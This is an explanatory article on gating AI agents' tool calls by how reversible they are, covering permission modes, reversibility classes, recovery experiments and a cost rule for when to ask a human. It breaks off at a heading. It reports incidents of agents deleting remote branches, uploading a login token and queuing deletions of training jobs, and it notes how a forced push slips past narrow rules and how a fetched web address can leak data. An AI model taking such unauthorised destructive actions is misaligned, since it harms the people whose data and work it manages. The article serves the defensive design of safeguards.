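# Grading AI agents' actions by how reversible they are

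## Agents, tool calls and permission categories

Grading by reversibility is a proposed way of governing AI agents, the systems that run commands, edit files and send messages on people's behalf. Before an agent acts, a check estimates how fully anyone could undo the effects. The agent takes more care when the effects seem harder to undo, for instance by making a backup first or asking a person. Most agents now use a coarser system, in which developers and users sort actions into permission categories, such as reading files, writing files or using the network, and allow, block or require approval for each category as a whole. These categories determine what an agent may do, but they mostly don't address what happens when a permitted action turns out to be a mistake. An estimate of reversibility might help in those cases.

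An agent is an AI system that acts through tools as well as producing text. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses nearly the same definition in its study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). A tool call is one request by the agent to run a tool with particular arguments, such as a web search for certain words or the deletion of a named file. The agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf and with whose authority it acts.

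### From an instruction to an executed command

A language model only produces text. A surrounding program, which developers call a harness, gives the model a list of tools, finds the tool requests in its output, runs them and returns the results. Anthropic's developer guide *How the agent loop works* gives an example in which a user asks Claude to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. In the first turn, the model requests the shell, the program that takes typed commands, with the argument `npm test`. The harness runs the command and returns output showing three failures. In the second turn, the model asks to read auth.ts and its test file. In the third, it requests an edit to auth.ts and another test run, and all three tests pass. In the fourth, it only tells the user that the bug is fixed, and the loop ends because the model has made no tool call.

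A command such as `npm test` does the same thing whether a person or a model typed it. Anthropic says that Claude Code, its coding agent, can do anything a user can do from the command line. The harness sits between the model's request and its execution, and a developer can add a gate there that approves, blocks or escalates a tool call before it runs. When a gate refuses a call, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result and typically tries another approach, so a gate achieves little if it stops one command but overlooks an equivalent one.

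### How permission categories work

Lecture slides from UT Austin reduce the subject to what the agent can access and when it must ask. OpenAI built its coding agent, Codex, around the same division. A sandbox, which the operating system enforces, limits where commands can write and whether they can reach the network. An approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. OpenAI's *Sandbox* documentation lists three common sandbox modes. In read-only mode, Codex can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In workspace-write mode, it can also edit files inside the project folder and run routine local commands. The third mode, "danger-full-access", removes the file and network limits. If a user combines it with the policy of never asking, Codex can act without either those limits or approval.

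Allowlists are finer-grained. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code can write allow, ask and deny rules for particular tools, or for commands whose text matches a pattern. The software checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. Docker, which makes software for packaging and running programs, uses the same three types of rules for its own agents but checks allow rules before ask rules. A command that matches both an allow rule and an ask rule therefore triggers a prompt in Claude Code but runs without one in Docker's agents.

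On top of the rules sit modes, which set the behaviour for everything the rules leave out. Anthropic currently offers six in Claude Code:

- Manual mode asks before most edits, commands and network access.
- Accept-edits mode lets file edits through, along with common file commands inside the working folder.
- Plan mode lets the agent explore and propose changes without editing the source code.
- Auto mode hands the review to a second model, a classifier, which blocks actions it judges risky. Interactive sessions now start in this mode by default.
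- Don't-ask mode refuses whatever would otherwise prompt the user, which suits automated runs with nobody watching.
- Bypass mode switches off the prompts and nearly all of the checks.

A single permission category can include actions with very different effects. The accept-edits class, for example, covers both `mkdir`, which creates an empty folder, and `rm`, which deletes files.

### The hints of the Model Context Protocol

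Agents increasingly reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools. A server that offers a tool can attach four yes-or-no hints about how the tool behaves, and the client (the agent's side of the connection) can use them to decide whether to ask for confirmation. By default, a tool without hints counts as the worst case on all four (Model Context Protocol maintainers, 2026).

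| Hint | What it declares | Default | What a client may do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool does not modify its environment | No | Skip the confirmation if the answer is yes |
| Destructive | Changes may destroy something, where an additive change would not | Yes | Show a warning first |
| Idempotent | Repeating the call with the same arguments has no further effect | No | Retry safely after a failure if the answer is yes |
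| Open-world | The tool deals with outside entities, as a web search does | Yes | Treat the output as untrusted |

Some clients use these hints to decide when to require approval. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always requires approval for a tool marked as destructive, even if it is also marked as read-only. But a server can provide false hints, so the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol tell clients to distrust hints from untrusted servers and to rely on sandboxes and network controls for guarantees. Many servers also provide no hints.

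The hints would be limited even if they were always honest. They are set in the tool's definition and stay the same for every call, so a tool that runs shell commands has the same label whether it is listing a folder or erasing it. None of the four hints shows whether a change can be undone. Sending an email, for example, only adds a message, but the sender cannot reliably take it back.

### What permissions are for

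Permissions record what the principal has authorized. A good part of OpenAI's (2026) description of how it runs Codex internally concerns identity. Employees' agents log in through the company's workspace, the operating system's keyring holds their credentials, and administrators set requirements that users cannot override.

Permissions also limit damage. An agent may misread its instructions or follow hostile ones planted in a web page, and a sandbox still restricts the agent in either case because it does not rely on the agent's understanding. The remaining purpose of permissions is audit. OpenAI logs prompts, approval decisions, tool results and blocked network requests so that its security staff can work out what an agent did and why. In *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, Amazon Web Services advises customers to log the reviewer's identity, reasons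 and time for every decision. The same guidance sorts actions into tiers partly by reversibility, so grading actions this way is already part of ordinary engineering advice.

Most of what permissions do is unrelated to whether an action can be undone. For example, an agent that reads a stranger's medical record leaves the database unchanged, but a permission should still stop it. An estimate of reversibility could therefore supplement permissions but could hardly replace them.

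### Two git commands in one category

Most software teams use a program called Git to keep the history of their code. Git stores that history as a chain of snapshots called commits. An ordinary `git commit` adds a snapshot to the copy on one developer's machine. Nobody else's copy changes, the earlier snapshots remain, and the developer can undo the commit with another command. A push sends commits to the copy that the team shares. Git normally rejects a push that would discard commits already on the shared branch, but a forced push overrides this check. The shared branch then matches the pusher's history and loses any commits that colleagues had added in the meantime. Atlassian, which makes tools for software teams, points out that the loss is sometimes reversible because a colleague may still have the missing work on their own machine. Recovery depends on someone noticing the loss and on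 someone having kept a copy.

A git commit and a git push fall into the same permission categories. Both write rather than read, both go through the shell tool, and a rule that allows every command beginning with `git` allows both. Both also fall outside the default sandbox in OpenAI's Codex, a commit because git's own folder is read-only there and a push because it needs the network. In full-access mode, both run.

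People can partly separate them by hand. A sample rule list from Anthropic allows `git commit` and denies `git push`, which blocks harmless pushes as well as forced ones. The same list allows any command of the form `git * main`, which matches a forced push to the main branch, so only the deny rule blocks it. A narrower rule against the `--force` option would miss the short form `-f` and a plus sign in front of the branch name, which has the same effect. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) warns that a simple instruction such as "reset the branch" can also hide a forced push or another command that loses data.

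The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode does better. By default, it allows an ordinary push to the repository the agent is working in and blocks a forced one. To lift the block, the user has to name the branch, and a general remark that forcing is fine is not enough. These rules still depend largely on the kind of command. A forced push that is harmless on a branch only the agent has ever used can erase a morning's work by several people on a busy one. Adam (2023), in *Git*, recommends a pair of Git options that take account of this difference by allowing a forced push only if there is evidence that the developer has seen and checked out the latest shared commits. Similarly, before a command that would discard uncommitted work, Claude Code runs `git status` and shows the classifier what could be lost.

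Claude Code copies each file before editing it, so that the user can undo the edit. Anthropic acknowledges that no such checkpoint exists for actions on remote databases, services and deployments. It relies on permissions for those actions, which are the hardest to undo.

### How often agents take irreversible actions

In a February 2026 study, Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which outside developers use to build on Claude, and had Claude classify them. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73% of the calls. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer.

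The main weakness of the 0.8% figure is that Claude judged each call separately, because the company could not link API calls into sessions. Deleting either an original or its backup is reversible while the other exists, so an agent could destroy the data in two steps that might each pass as harmless. A small share of calls can also affect a large share of sessions. If irreversible calls fell at random, which they surely do not, about a third of fifty-call sessions would contain at least one. The sampling probably also lowers the figure. Agents that make many calls fill more of the sample, nearly half of all the calls came from software engineering, and repeated edits to local files are among the easier actions to reverse.

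Privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the data behind the labels by hand. Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so Anthropic treats the 80% figure as an upper bound on the share of calls with direct human oversight. Claude also couldn't tell real actions from tests, and several of the riskiest clusters looked like security evaluations. The data come from one company's customers in late 2025 and early 2026.

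Having a human in the loop also doesn't guarantee that someone approves each action before it runs. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers, which Anthropic interprets as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is a sensible way to supervise file edits, but it doesn't help much with a forced push, because the interruption comes after the damage.

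Permission prompts do not guarantee that users pay attention either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers also had none of their own projects at risk, so engineers protecting their own data might well do better. The decline within sessions is harder to dismiss, as testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

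### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Much of the theory of irreversible actions comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. The *state* is everything about the world that affects what happens next, such as the files on a machine, the shared branch and colleagues' copies. Agents usually see only part of it. An *action* is a choice that may change the state, such as a tool call by a language-model agent. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state; in a language-model agent, the model and its instructions serve as the policy. *Reward* is a number the agent receives after each action, which the designer sets to be high when things go well.

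A *discount*, written γ and usually set a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the total that the agent tries to maximise is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … The *Q-value* of an action is the total that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts well afterwards. In symbols, where s′ is the state that follows and a′ ranges over the actions available there:

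Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 10 for getting its work onto the shared branch, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. A forced push earns the reward at once, so its Q-value is 10. The careful route is to fetch the colleagues' commits, merge them and then push. This earns the same reward two steps later, so its Q-value is 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1, and an agent that maximises discounted reward forces the push. If the designer subtracts 20 whenever a colleague's commits disappear, and a forced push has probability p of removing some, the Q-value of forcing falls to 10 − 20p. The careful route then has the higher Q-value when p exceeds 0.095. This comparison requires an estimate of p from the agent and a defensible reason for the designer's choice of 20.

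## What makes an action reversible

The most exact definition of a reversible action comes from automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. An action is reversible if some sequence of further actions leads back to the state before it. This definition is incomplete for files, databases and messages because it leaves out who undoes the action, how long they have, what resources they need and how likely they are to succeed.

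### The definition in classical planning

A planner describes the world with a list of facts, and a state is the set of facts that are true. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can run, and effects, which add facts to the state or remove them. Write a[s] for the state that results from running action a in state s, and π for a sequence of actions. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, define reversibility relative to a set S of states, because people may find an action easy to undo in some circumstances and impossible to undo in others. There are two variants:

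- Action a is *reversible* in S if, for every state s in S where a can run, some sequence π gives π[a[s]] = s. Different states may need different sequences.
- Action a is *uniformly reversible* in S if one and the same sequence π gives π[a[s]] = s for all of those states.

In *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, Morak, Chrpa and colleagues give the example of loading a package onto a truck. Unloading the package at the same place undoes the loading, whatever else is true at the time, so loading is uniformly reversible.

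Faber and colleagues also describe a tiny domain with one fact and two actions, which one can read as a setting that is either on or off. "Switch off" can run only when the setting is on, so "switch on" always undoes it. But "switch on" can run in either state. If the setting was off, undoing "switch on" means switching it off again. If it was already on, undoing it means doing nothing. No single sequence works for both states, so "switch on" is reversible but not uniformly reversible, and someone has to know what the setting was before to undo it.

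Most tool calls resemble "switch on". A command that writes a file gives the same result whatever the file contained before, so the earlier contents can't be recovered from the result. Uniform reversibility is therefore too strict a standard for most agents' work. The non-uniform variant is too generous, because it requires only that some sequence of actions would undo the change. Typing the right keys would restore any overwritten file, so overwriting the only copy of a novel counts as reversible even if the author has no record of which keys to press.

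Whether an action is reversible is also hard to compute. Faber and colleagues report that deciding whether an action is uniformly reversible in every state is NP-complete even if the reverse sequence has to be fairly short, so no known method is fast in all cases. Morak and colleagues proved that no algorithm can settle every case when actions take parameters and the condition on states can be any logical formula. These results assume a complete description of every action's effects, which nobody has written for a shell.

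### Certainty, cost, time and party

Real actions often have more than one possible outcome, and so do the actions that would undo them. *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (Med, Chrpa et al., 2024) extends the definition to such cases. In its example, an agent airs a room by opening the door and the window. Closing the window in a draught may break it, and the agent has no way to mend it. Airing the room is then *weakly* reversible, meaning that the agent has a chance of undoing every effect. If the agent can shut the door first and close the window without a draught, the action is *strongly* reversible, meaning that the agent is guaranteed to succeed.

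A guarantee of this kind can still be expensive. Suppose an agent tosses a coin that lay heads up and wants to undo the toss. It can toss again until heads comes up, which is certain to happen eventually, but nobody can say how many tosses it will take. (The agent also has to remember that the coin lay heads up, as with the setting above.)

Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, give each action a cost and ask whether an agent can undo an action within a budget. They calculate the cost of undoing it in the best case, where every step of the recovery goes well, and in the worst case. Their example is a shopping agent for which most actions cost 1 and returning a delivered item costs 10. Adding an item to the cart costs at most 1 to undo. Undoing an order costs more. If the shop has not shipped the item, the agent can cancel, search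 for the item again and put it back in the cart, for a total of 3. If the shop has shipped it, the agent has to return it before searching again, for a total of 12. The best-case cost of undoing the order is 12, because it has to cover both outcomes. The worst-case cost has no limit, since the item may sell out again each time the agent tries to put it back in the cart.

Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask a human before taking any action whose worst-case cost of reversal has no acceptable limit. They tested 1,871 actions from standard planning problems and found that 900 had a possible way back from every outcome. Of these, 383 had a finite worst-case cost. Another 506 had a guaranteed return with no limit on its cost, but 504 of those came from a single air-travel domain, so the proportion is weak evidence about actions in general. The method, which is sound, showed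 158 actions to be irreversible and left 813 undecided, even though the problems were small and completely described.

An action can become harder to reverse while the agent does nothing, because the world changes on its own. In the shopping model, shipping is one possible result of placing the order. In a real shop, the order ships some hours later, and the cost of undoing it rises from 3 to 12. Similarly, when a service keeps deleted items for thirty days, the agent has only that long to restore them.

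Reversibility also depends on who can undo the action. A cloud provider's engineers may be able to recover a deleted database from their own backups when the customer cannot. The customer's agent then has to treat the deletion as something that only the provider can undo, and only if it agrees to.

### Three conditions and five classes

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

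1. Someone has recorded the prior state in full, either in a version history that is still accessible or in a copy made before the action.
2. The principal can already write that state back without another person's intervention.
3. No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Requiring a record closes the gap in the planning definition, because deleting a novel no longer counts as reversible just because someone could in theory retype it. An audit log may satisfy this requirement and still fail the other two. The same is true of a forced push when the only surviving copy of the lost commits is on a colleague's laptop, since the principal needs the colleague's help to restore them.

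Waghmare and Sufi use these conditions to define five classes, which they also apply to a registry of 536 real tools. All the examples below except the message come from the tools they tested.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since the call changes nothing outside the agent | Viewing the changes selected for the next git commit | Act |
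| R1, restorable | Writing back the recorded state, with all three conditions met | Making a git commit | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action that reaches an acceptable state at a limited, knowable cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Clearing git's staging area, the set of changes selected for the next commit | Ask every time |
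| R4, irreversible | Nothing anyone can do | Delivering a message to outsiders; running a database command that overwrites values | Never act without explicit authorisation |

A call takes the class of its worst effect, and a call the system does not recognise counts as R4. The class also depends on what the operator has prepared, although no backup can lower the class of a disclosure. The database command is R4 because it takes effect at once and the tool keeps no copy of the old values. If the operator's system saves those values first and confirms the save, the operator can lower the class to R1.

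R3 is the least coherent of the five classes. It covers recoveries that need a human, along with all changes to access rights, credentials, availability and physical state, even though an administrator might restore a colleague's access with one click. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the class combines two ideas. This breadth may be prudent, but it mixes how hard a change is to undo with how much it matters.

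*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) instead uses four classes: idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible. This scheme is simpler but doesn't distinguish actions by who can carry out the recovery. It lists creating and deleting a file as a reversible pair, which can mislead. Deleting a new file undoes its creation, but creating a file undoes a deletion only if somebody still has the contents.

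### Restoration and compensation

The distinction between R1 and R2 long predates AI agents. Databases group operations into transactions, which either take effect completely or leave no trace. To guarantee this, a database usually locks the data a transaction is using, so a transaction that lasts for hours can hold up other work for that long. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting long transactions into a sequence of shorter ones, called a saga, so that other work can run in between. The database guarantees that it will either finish the whole sequence or run compensating transactions to make up for the part it completed. For example, if a saga books a flight but then fails to book a hotel, a compensating transaction cancels the flight booking.

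Restoration returns the affected state to exactly what it was, while compensation takes a further action to reach an acceptable state. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, explain why databases need compensation, though it is weaker. Once other transactions have read a transaction's results and acted on them, restoring the old values is no longer enough. Cancelling those transactions too can lead to a long chain of further cancellations. Compensation leaves the later work in place and aims only for a consistent state. That state may differ from the one that would have existed if the transaction had never run, as Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* also warns software developers.

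Restoring an earlier state can do more damage than compensating for the action. Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency and Correctness in Data-Oriented Workflow Systems*, describe a shop that reserves stock for an order and then has to abandon it. Suppose the count was 10 and the order reserved 1, leaving 9. Another customer then reserves 2, leaving 7. Restoring the old value of 10 would erase the other customer's reservation. Adding 1 compensates for the abandoned order and gives the correct count of 8.

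Stock counts are easy to reverse because additions and subtractions can run in any order. Stonebraker and colleagues describe an employee who gets a 10% raise and then a separate $5 raise. Together, the raises bring a $100 salary to $115. Dividing by 1.1 to remove the 10% raise leaves about $104.55, but with only the $5 raise the employee should have $105. A programmer has to work out the right compensating action for each such change, and it depends on what has happened since.

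Requiring an agent to restore the exact earlier state can also add steps the user doesn't want. The shopping agent takes 12 steps to undo a shipped order, and 2 of them are finding the item again and putting it back in the cart. A customer who no longer wants the item would prefer the return alone.

### What the recovery experiments found

Waghmare and Sufi tested several undo procedures on files, git repositories, databases and web pages they had made for the purpose. In the file experiment, a program saved a copy of a text file before the agent edited it. In some trials, a colleague then edited the file too. Finally, the researchers tried to remove the agent's edit in three ways.

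Restoring the whole saved file erased the colleague's work in all eight trials where the colleague had edited the file after the agent. A more cautious rule restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit. This protected the colleague's work every time but left the agent's mistake in place. The last method was a three-way merge, which compares the saved original with both the agent's version and the current one to work out who changed what. It removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's in all four trials where the two had edited separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged.

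By the planning definition, the procedure that erased the colleague's edit fully succeeded, because it returned the file to its exact state before the agent changed it. Restoring the original state is therefore safe only while nobody else has built on the agent's change. Once someone has, a sensible measure of recovery has to account for the later work as well as the original state.

The git experiment tested undoing a commit, a standard example of a harmless action. The usual method is a soft reset, which moves the branch back one commit and leaves the files unchanged. After an ordinary commit, this restored everything the researchers measured. After a commit that completed a pending merge, the step that joins two lines of work, it restored the files and the history but not the markers git uses to detect a merge in progress. A developer who then committed again would record an ordinary commit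 without the link to the other line of work.

The soft reset also went wrong when a colleague had added a later commit. Going back one commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch instead of the agent's, though the colleague's file stayed on disk. A simple check prevented this by blocking the reset unless the agent's commit was still the latest.

The results from SQLite, a widely used database, follow the same pattern. In the simplest case, deleting a newly created table restored the original state. If the table numbered its rows automatically, an empty internal table stayed behind, so Waghmare and Sufi class table creation as compensable. If someone had added a row in the meantime, deleting the table destroyed that row, even though the database then looked exactly as it had at the start. An overwritten value could be restored only if the researchers had saved it beforehand, and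 their procedure left the row unchanged if someone had edited it since.

In the browser experiment, the researchers typed a draft into a web form, closed the tab and used the browser's command to reopen it.

| Where the draft was | Chromium | Firefox | Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, no saving | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| Plain text box, page saves every change in the browser | Kept | Kept | Kept |
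| Rich-text editor, no saving | Lost | Lost | Lost |

The differences may come from the test setup rather than the browsers, because the researchers operated Safari through its normal desktop interface and ran the other two automatically without a visible window. Either way, the description "close tab" is too coarse to show whether the action is reversible.

These are small tests on invented data, with two or four variants of each case, and Waghmare and Sufi picked the cases to probe particular claims. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how often recoveries fail in practice. But one counterexample refutes an unconditional claim such as "a git commit is restorable", and the experiments produced several.

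Before committing, an agent can check whether a merge is pending, and before closing a tab, it can save the draft. But it cannot know whether a colleague will edit the file in the next hour, so any estimate of reversibility is partly a forecast. The estimate becomes less reliable the longer a mistake goes unnoticed.

### Messages that people have read, and refunds

If an agent posts a message to a customer channel and deletes it a minute later, the channel returns to its earlier state, but anyone who read the message still knows what it said. Waghmare and Sufi classify intended delivery to outsiders as R4 even when the sender can delete the stored message. Zhai and colleagues classify a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction.

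Each view fits some messages. A correction is enough when an agent sends the wrong time for a meeting, but it does little when the agent sends a customer's medical history to the wrong address. A leaked password falls in between, because the owner can prevent harm by changing it before anyone uses it. Whether an agent can compensate for a message depends on the message's content and who reads it, which is a reason to treat R4 as the default for messages and make exceptions for particular kinds.

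The disagreement also shows how much an action's reversibility depends on what counts as part of the state. In planning, the state contains whatever facts the designer lists. If those facts leave out what people know, deleting a message completely undoes sending it. Waghmare and Sufi draw this boundary partly by convention. When an action sends a notification only incidentally, they class the action by how recoverable the underlying change is. They accept that a stricter reviewer who counts every notification as a disclosure might assign a higher class.

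A refund returns the buyer's money but leaves the purchase's other effects to be dealt with separately. Korth and colleagues note that the shop may have ordered new stock from its supplier and added the buyer to a mailing list, and that its policy may offer store credit instead of cash. Under the R2 definition, a purchase is compensable only if the principal can know the cost in advance and accepts any effects the refund doesn't undo. A ticket with a published cancellation fee meets that standard. A ticket whose refund depends on the airline's goodwill would fall into R3, or into R4 if the airline refuses.

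### Sequences of reversible steps

Under the planning definition, a sequence of reversible actions is itself reversible. Suppose an agent runs action a₁ and then a₂. If plan π₁ undoes a₁ in the state where a₁ ran, and plan π₂ undoes a₂ in the state where a₂ ran, then running π₂ followed by π₁ returns to the starting state. The same argument applies to any number of steps. Yet agents can cause permanent losses through steps that each looked reversible.

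People usually misjudge whether an action is reversible because they assess it against the wrong state of the system. For example, deleting a file is reversible while a backup exists, but not once the agent has deleted the backup. A check that classified both deletions in advance would miss this change.

Disclosure works the same way. Reading a private file changes nothing, and fetching a web page usually doesn't either. But a web address can carry text to whoever runs the site, so an agent that has read the file can give away its contents by fetching a page. In Waghmare and Sufi's system, once an agent has read data in a session, any later call that could send data outside rises to R4 unless the operator has approved every destination in advance. The rule is blunt because it applies even when the data isn't confidential, but it does account for what the agent has learned.

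The cost of undoing actions also adds up. Capping the cost for each step does not cap the total when the number of steps is unknown. If all goes well, returning one shipped order costs the shopping agent at most a modest amount, but returning fifty at 12 each costs 600. The chance of undoing every step also falls as the sequence grows. If each of twenty steps has an independent 99% chance of being undone, the agent has about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of undoing all twenty. The deadline for undoing an early step may also pass while the agent works on later ones.

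Zhai and colleagues argue that even a better agent cannot avoid these costs once it has acted. If a user changes the instructions after the agent has booked a ticket, someone has to pay the cancellation fee, however well the agent plans from then on. Their proof does little more than spell out their definitions, but it has a useful practical consequence, which is that developers can reduce the costs by giving tools an undo function or reordering the steps.

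Stonebraker and colleagues recommend that a step nobody can undo, such as dispensing cash from a drawer, come last, after everything that might fail has succeeded. They recommend splitting a process with several such steps into several processes, each ending in one. An agent that plans as it goes may not know which step is the last, so it can follow this rule only roughly, for instance by putting off emails and payments until the rest of the task is done.

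### Severity, authorisation and confidence

Reversibility is easy to confuse with three other things an operator would want to know about an action. One is severity, or how much harm the action does. If an agent switches off a hospital's records system, it can switch it back on an hour later, but patients may suffer in the meantime. An action can also be irreversible but harmless, such as sending a thank-you note that someone has already read.

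An action is authorised if the principal has permitted it. A user who tells an agent to close an old account and permanently erase its contents has authorised an irreversible action, and the agent may carry it out. Waghmare and Sufi allow for this, since their R4 label only stops an agent from acting on its own initiative.

An agent's confidence that an action is correct is separate from whether the action can be reversed. An agent may be 99% sure that a folder contains only temporary files, and so judge that deleting it is unlikely to be a mistake. But if the folder turns out to hold someone's thesis, recovering it depends on whether there is a copy.

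## The argument for matching caution to reversibility

The case for grading actions by reversibility rests on five premises:

1. Agents will make mistakes.
2. People notice many of those mistakes only after the agent has acted.
3. A mistake that somebody can undo costs little.
4. Human attention is scarce, so nobody can check every action with care.
5. A person or a program can estimate, before an action runs, whether anyone could undo it.

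If all five hold, people should scrutinize actions more closely the harder they are to reverse. This reasoning compares actions that are otherwise alike. Most real actions also differ in how likely they are to be wrong and how much harm they would do, so a usable rule has to include those factors too.

### How well the premises hold

The argument's least disputable premise is that agents make mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal log of incidents in which agents deleted remote git branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster and tried to restructure a live database. In another logged incident, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Anthropic attributes such behaviour to overeagerness and honest mistakes about what a command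 will affect, neither of which requires a hostile agent.

A competent agent might slow down before a dangerous command, so it could make mistakes least often on its riskiest actions. That would undercut the argument only if the error rate fell about as fast as the stakes rose. If a permanent loss is a thousand times worse than a reversible one, the agent's error rate would have to be about a thousand times lower when deleting than when editing.

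People do catch many mistakes late, and some safeguards rely on this. Claude Code skips its classifier for edits inside the project folder because developers can review them afterwards in the version history. Dayos, an enterprise software company, used similar reasoning to automate about 60% of its internal IT tickets, and a reviewer audits a sample of the agent's decisions every two weeks, according to a case study in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). But if a service keeps deleted items for only a week, an audit every two weeks will find some deletions too late. An estimate of reversibility therefore has to include the chance that somebody notices in time. If a backup system can restore a file 99% of the time, and somebody notices the loss in time 90% of the time, the file will be recovered only about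 89% of the time.

The premise that mistakes do little harm if they can be undone is the weakest as worded. Inside Anthropic, auto mode once stopped an agent that was trying to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a cluster runs programs. The agent had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Engineers could have restarted the jobs, but they would have lost time and any unsaved progress. Waghmare and Sufi similarly point out that people can suffer serious harm before compensation arrives. The losses from a mistake that can be undone should be estimated case by case.

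Anthropic's paid testers rarely stopped a dangerous command, which shows that attention is scarce. Scarce attention also weakens permission categories. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node script, which in practice allows almost anything. However, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that they read the plans, but it doesn't show that they spot more danger in them, since users often reject a plan just because they want a different one.

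Whether grading by reversibility saves attention depends on which actions the operator requires approval for. About 0.8% of the calls in Anthropic's large sample appeared irreversible, so a gate that prompted only for those would interrupt once in 125 calls on average. Waghmare and Sufi's gate prompts for every action it can't class as harmless or restorable. In their replay of 1,209 recorded runs without attacks, it would have prompted 1,904 times in 8,761 calls, or about 22% of the time, compared with 1,895 times for a simple read/write rule. A gate this cautious doesn't produce fewer prompts than the simple rule, so any benefit has to come from prompting for better-chosen actions.

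The last premise is that an action's reversibility can be estimated in advance. Several systems attempt this, including *POLAR* (2026), which scores, before a tool call runs, whether the call could be undone or compensated for. How accurate such estimates are and whether an agent will act on a good one are empirical questions.

### A rule for when to ask

Suppose an action has a chance p of being a mistake. If it is one, somebody can undo it with probability r, at a cost c that includes any harm done in the meantime. Otherwise the mistake causes a permanent loss L. Asking a person first costs k in attention and delay, and for now assume that the person catches every mistake. Without asking, the expected loss is

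p[rc + (1 − r)L]

and the agent should ask whenever this exceeds k. If the permanent loss is larger than the cost of undoing, the agent should ask when

r < (L − k/p) / (L − c)

Suppose an agent makes mistakes 2% of the time, and the loss is 1 for a mistake that somebody can undo, 1,000 for a permanent one and 0.5 for asking first. The agent should then act without asking only if the chance that the action can be undone is above 975/999, or about 0.976. It should ask even about an action that somebody could undo 97 times out of 100. The threshold is this high because a 2% chance of losing 1,000 is an expected loss of 20, which is forty times the loss from asking.

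The other quantities can matter more than reversibility. If the permanent loss is 20 instead of 1,000, the expected loss never exceeds 0.4, so the agent shouldn't ask even when nobody can undo the action. If the loss from having to undo the action is 100 instead of 1, the expected loss is at least 2, so the agent should ask even when it is certain that somebody can undo the action.

A threshold of 0.976 also requires more precision than anyone should expect from a rough five-class scale, but mistakes close to the threshold do little harm. At r = 0.96, acting without asking has an expected loss of 0.82, compared with 0.5 for asking. Overconfidence does much more harm if an agent estimates r at 0.99 when it is really 0.5, because it then acts without asking and the expected loss is about 10. An estimator that sometimes underestimates r will therefore do less damage than one that sometimes overestimates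 it.

In *CASEL*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) propose a rule of similar form with more choices than acting or asking. Their controller multiplies the estimated chance of failure by the estimated size of the consequence, then compares several responses, including running the call directly, checking it with a further step, trying it in a sandbox and asking a human. It picks the one with the lowest total of remaining expected harm, computation and human effort. Reversibility determines which responses are available; for example, the controller cannot try an irreversible commitment in a sandbox.

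Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on simulated runs of twenty actions each and counted the runs that contained at least one serious error. With the same amount of computing, a gate based only on the chance of failure let through serious errors in 14.75% of runs, compared with 7.02% for the full rule. Ranking actions by the chance of failure multiplied by the consequence did slightly better, at 5.82%, but sent 45% more actions to humans.

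Zhang and colleagues credit reversibility with most of the gain, because the rate rose to 15.53% when they removed it from the routing. But that version could only verify actions. It lacked the two strongest safeguards, the sandbox and human approval, so the comparison can't separate the value of knowing what is reversible from that of better safeguards. The simulation also assumed that human approval removes 96% of errors, far more than the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers managed.

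They also tried giving each run a fixed risk budget, but this made things worse, with serious errors in 11.82% of runs. A budget seems a natural way to stop small risks from adding up, but once the agent had used it up, the controller escalated low-risk actions late in the run and wasted scrutiny on them.

### When reviewers miss mistakes

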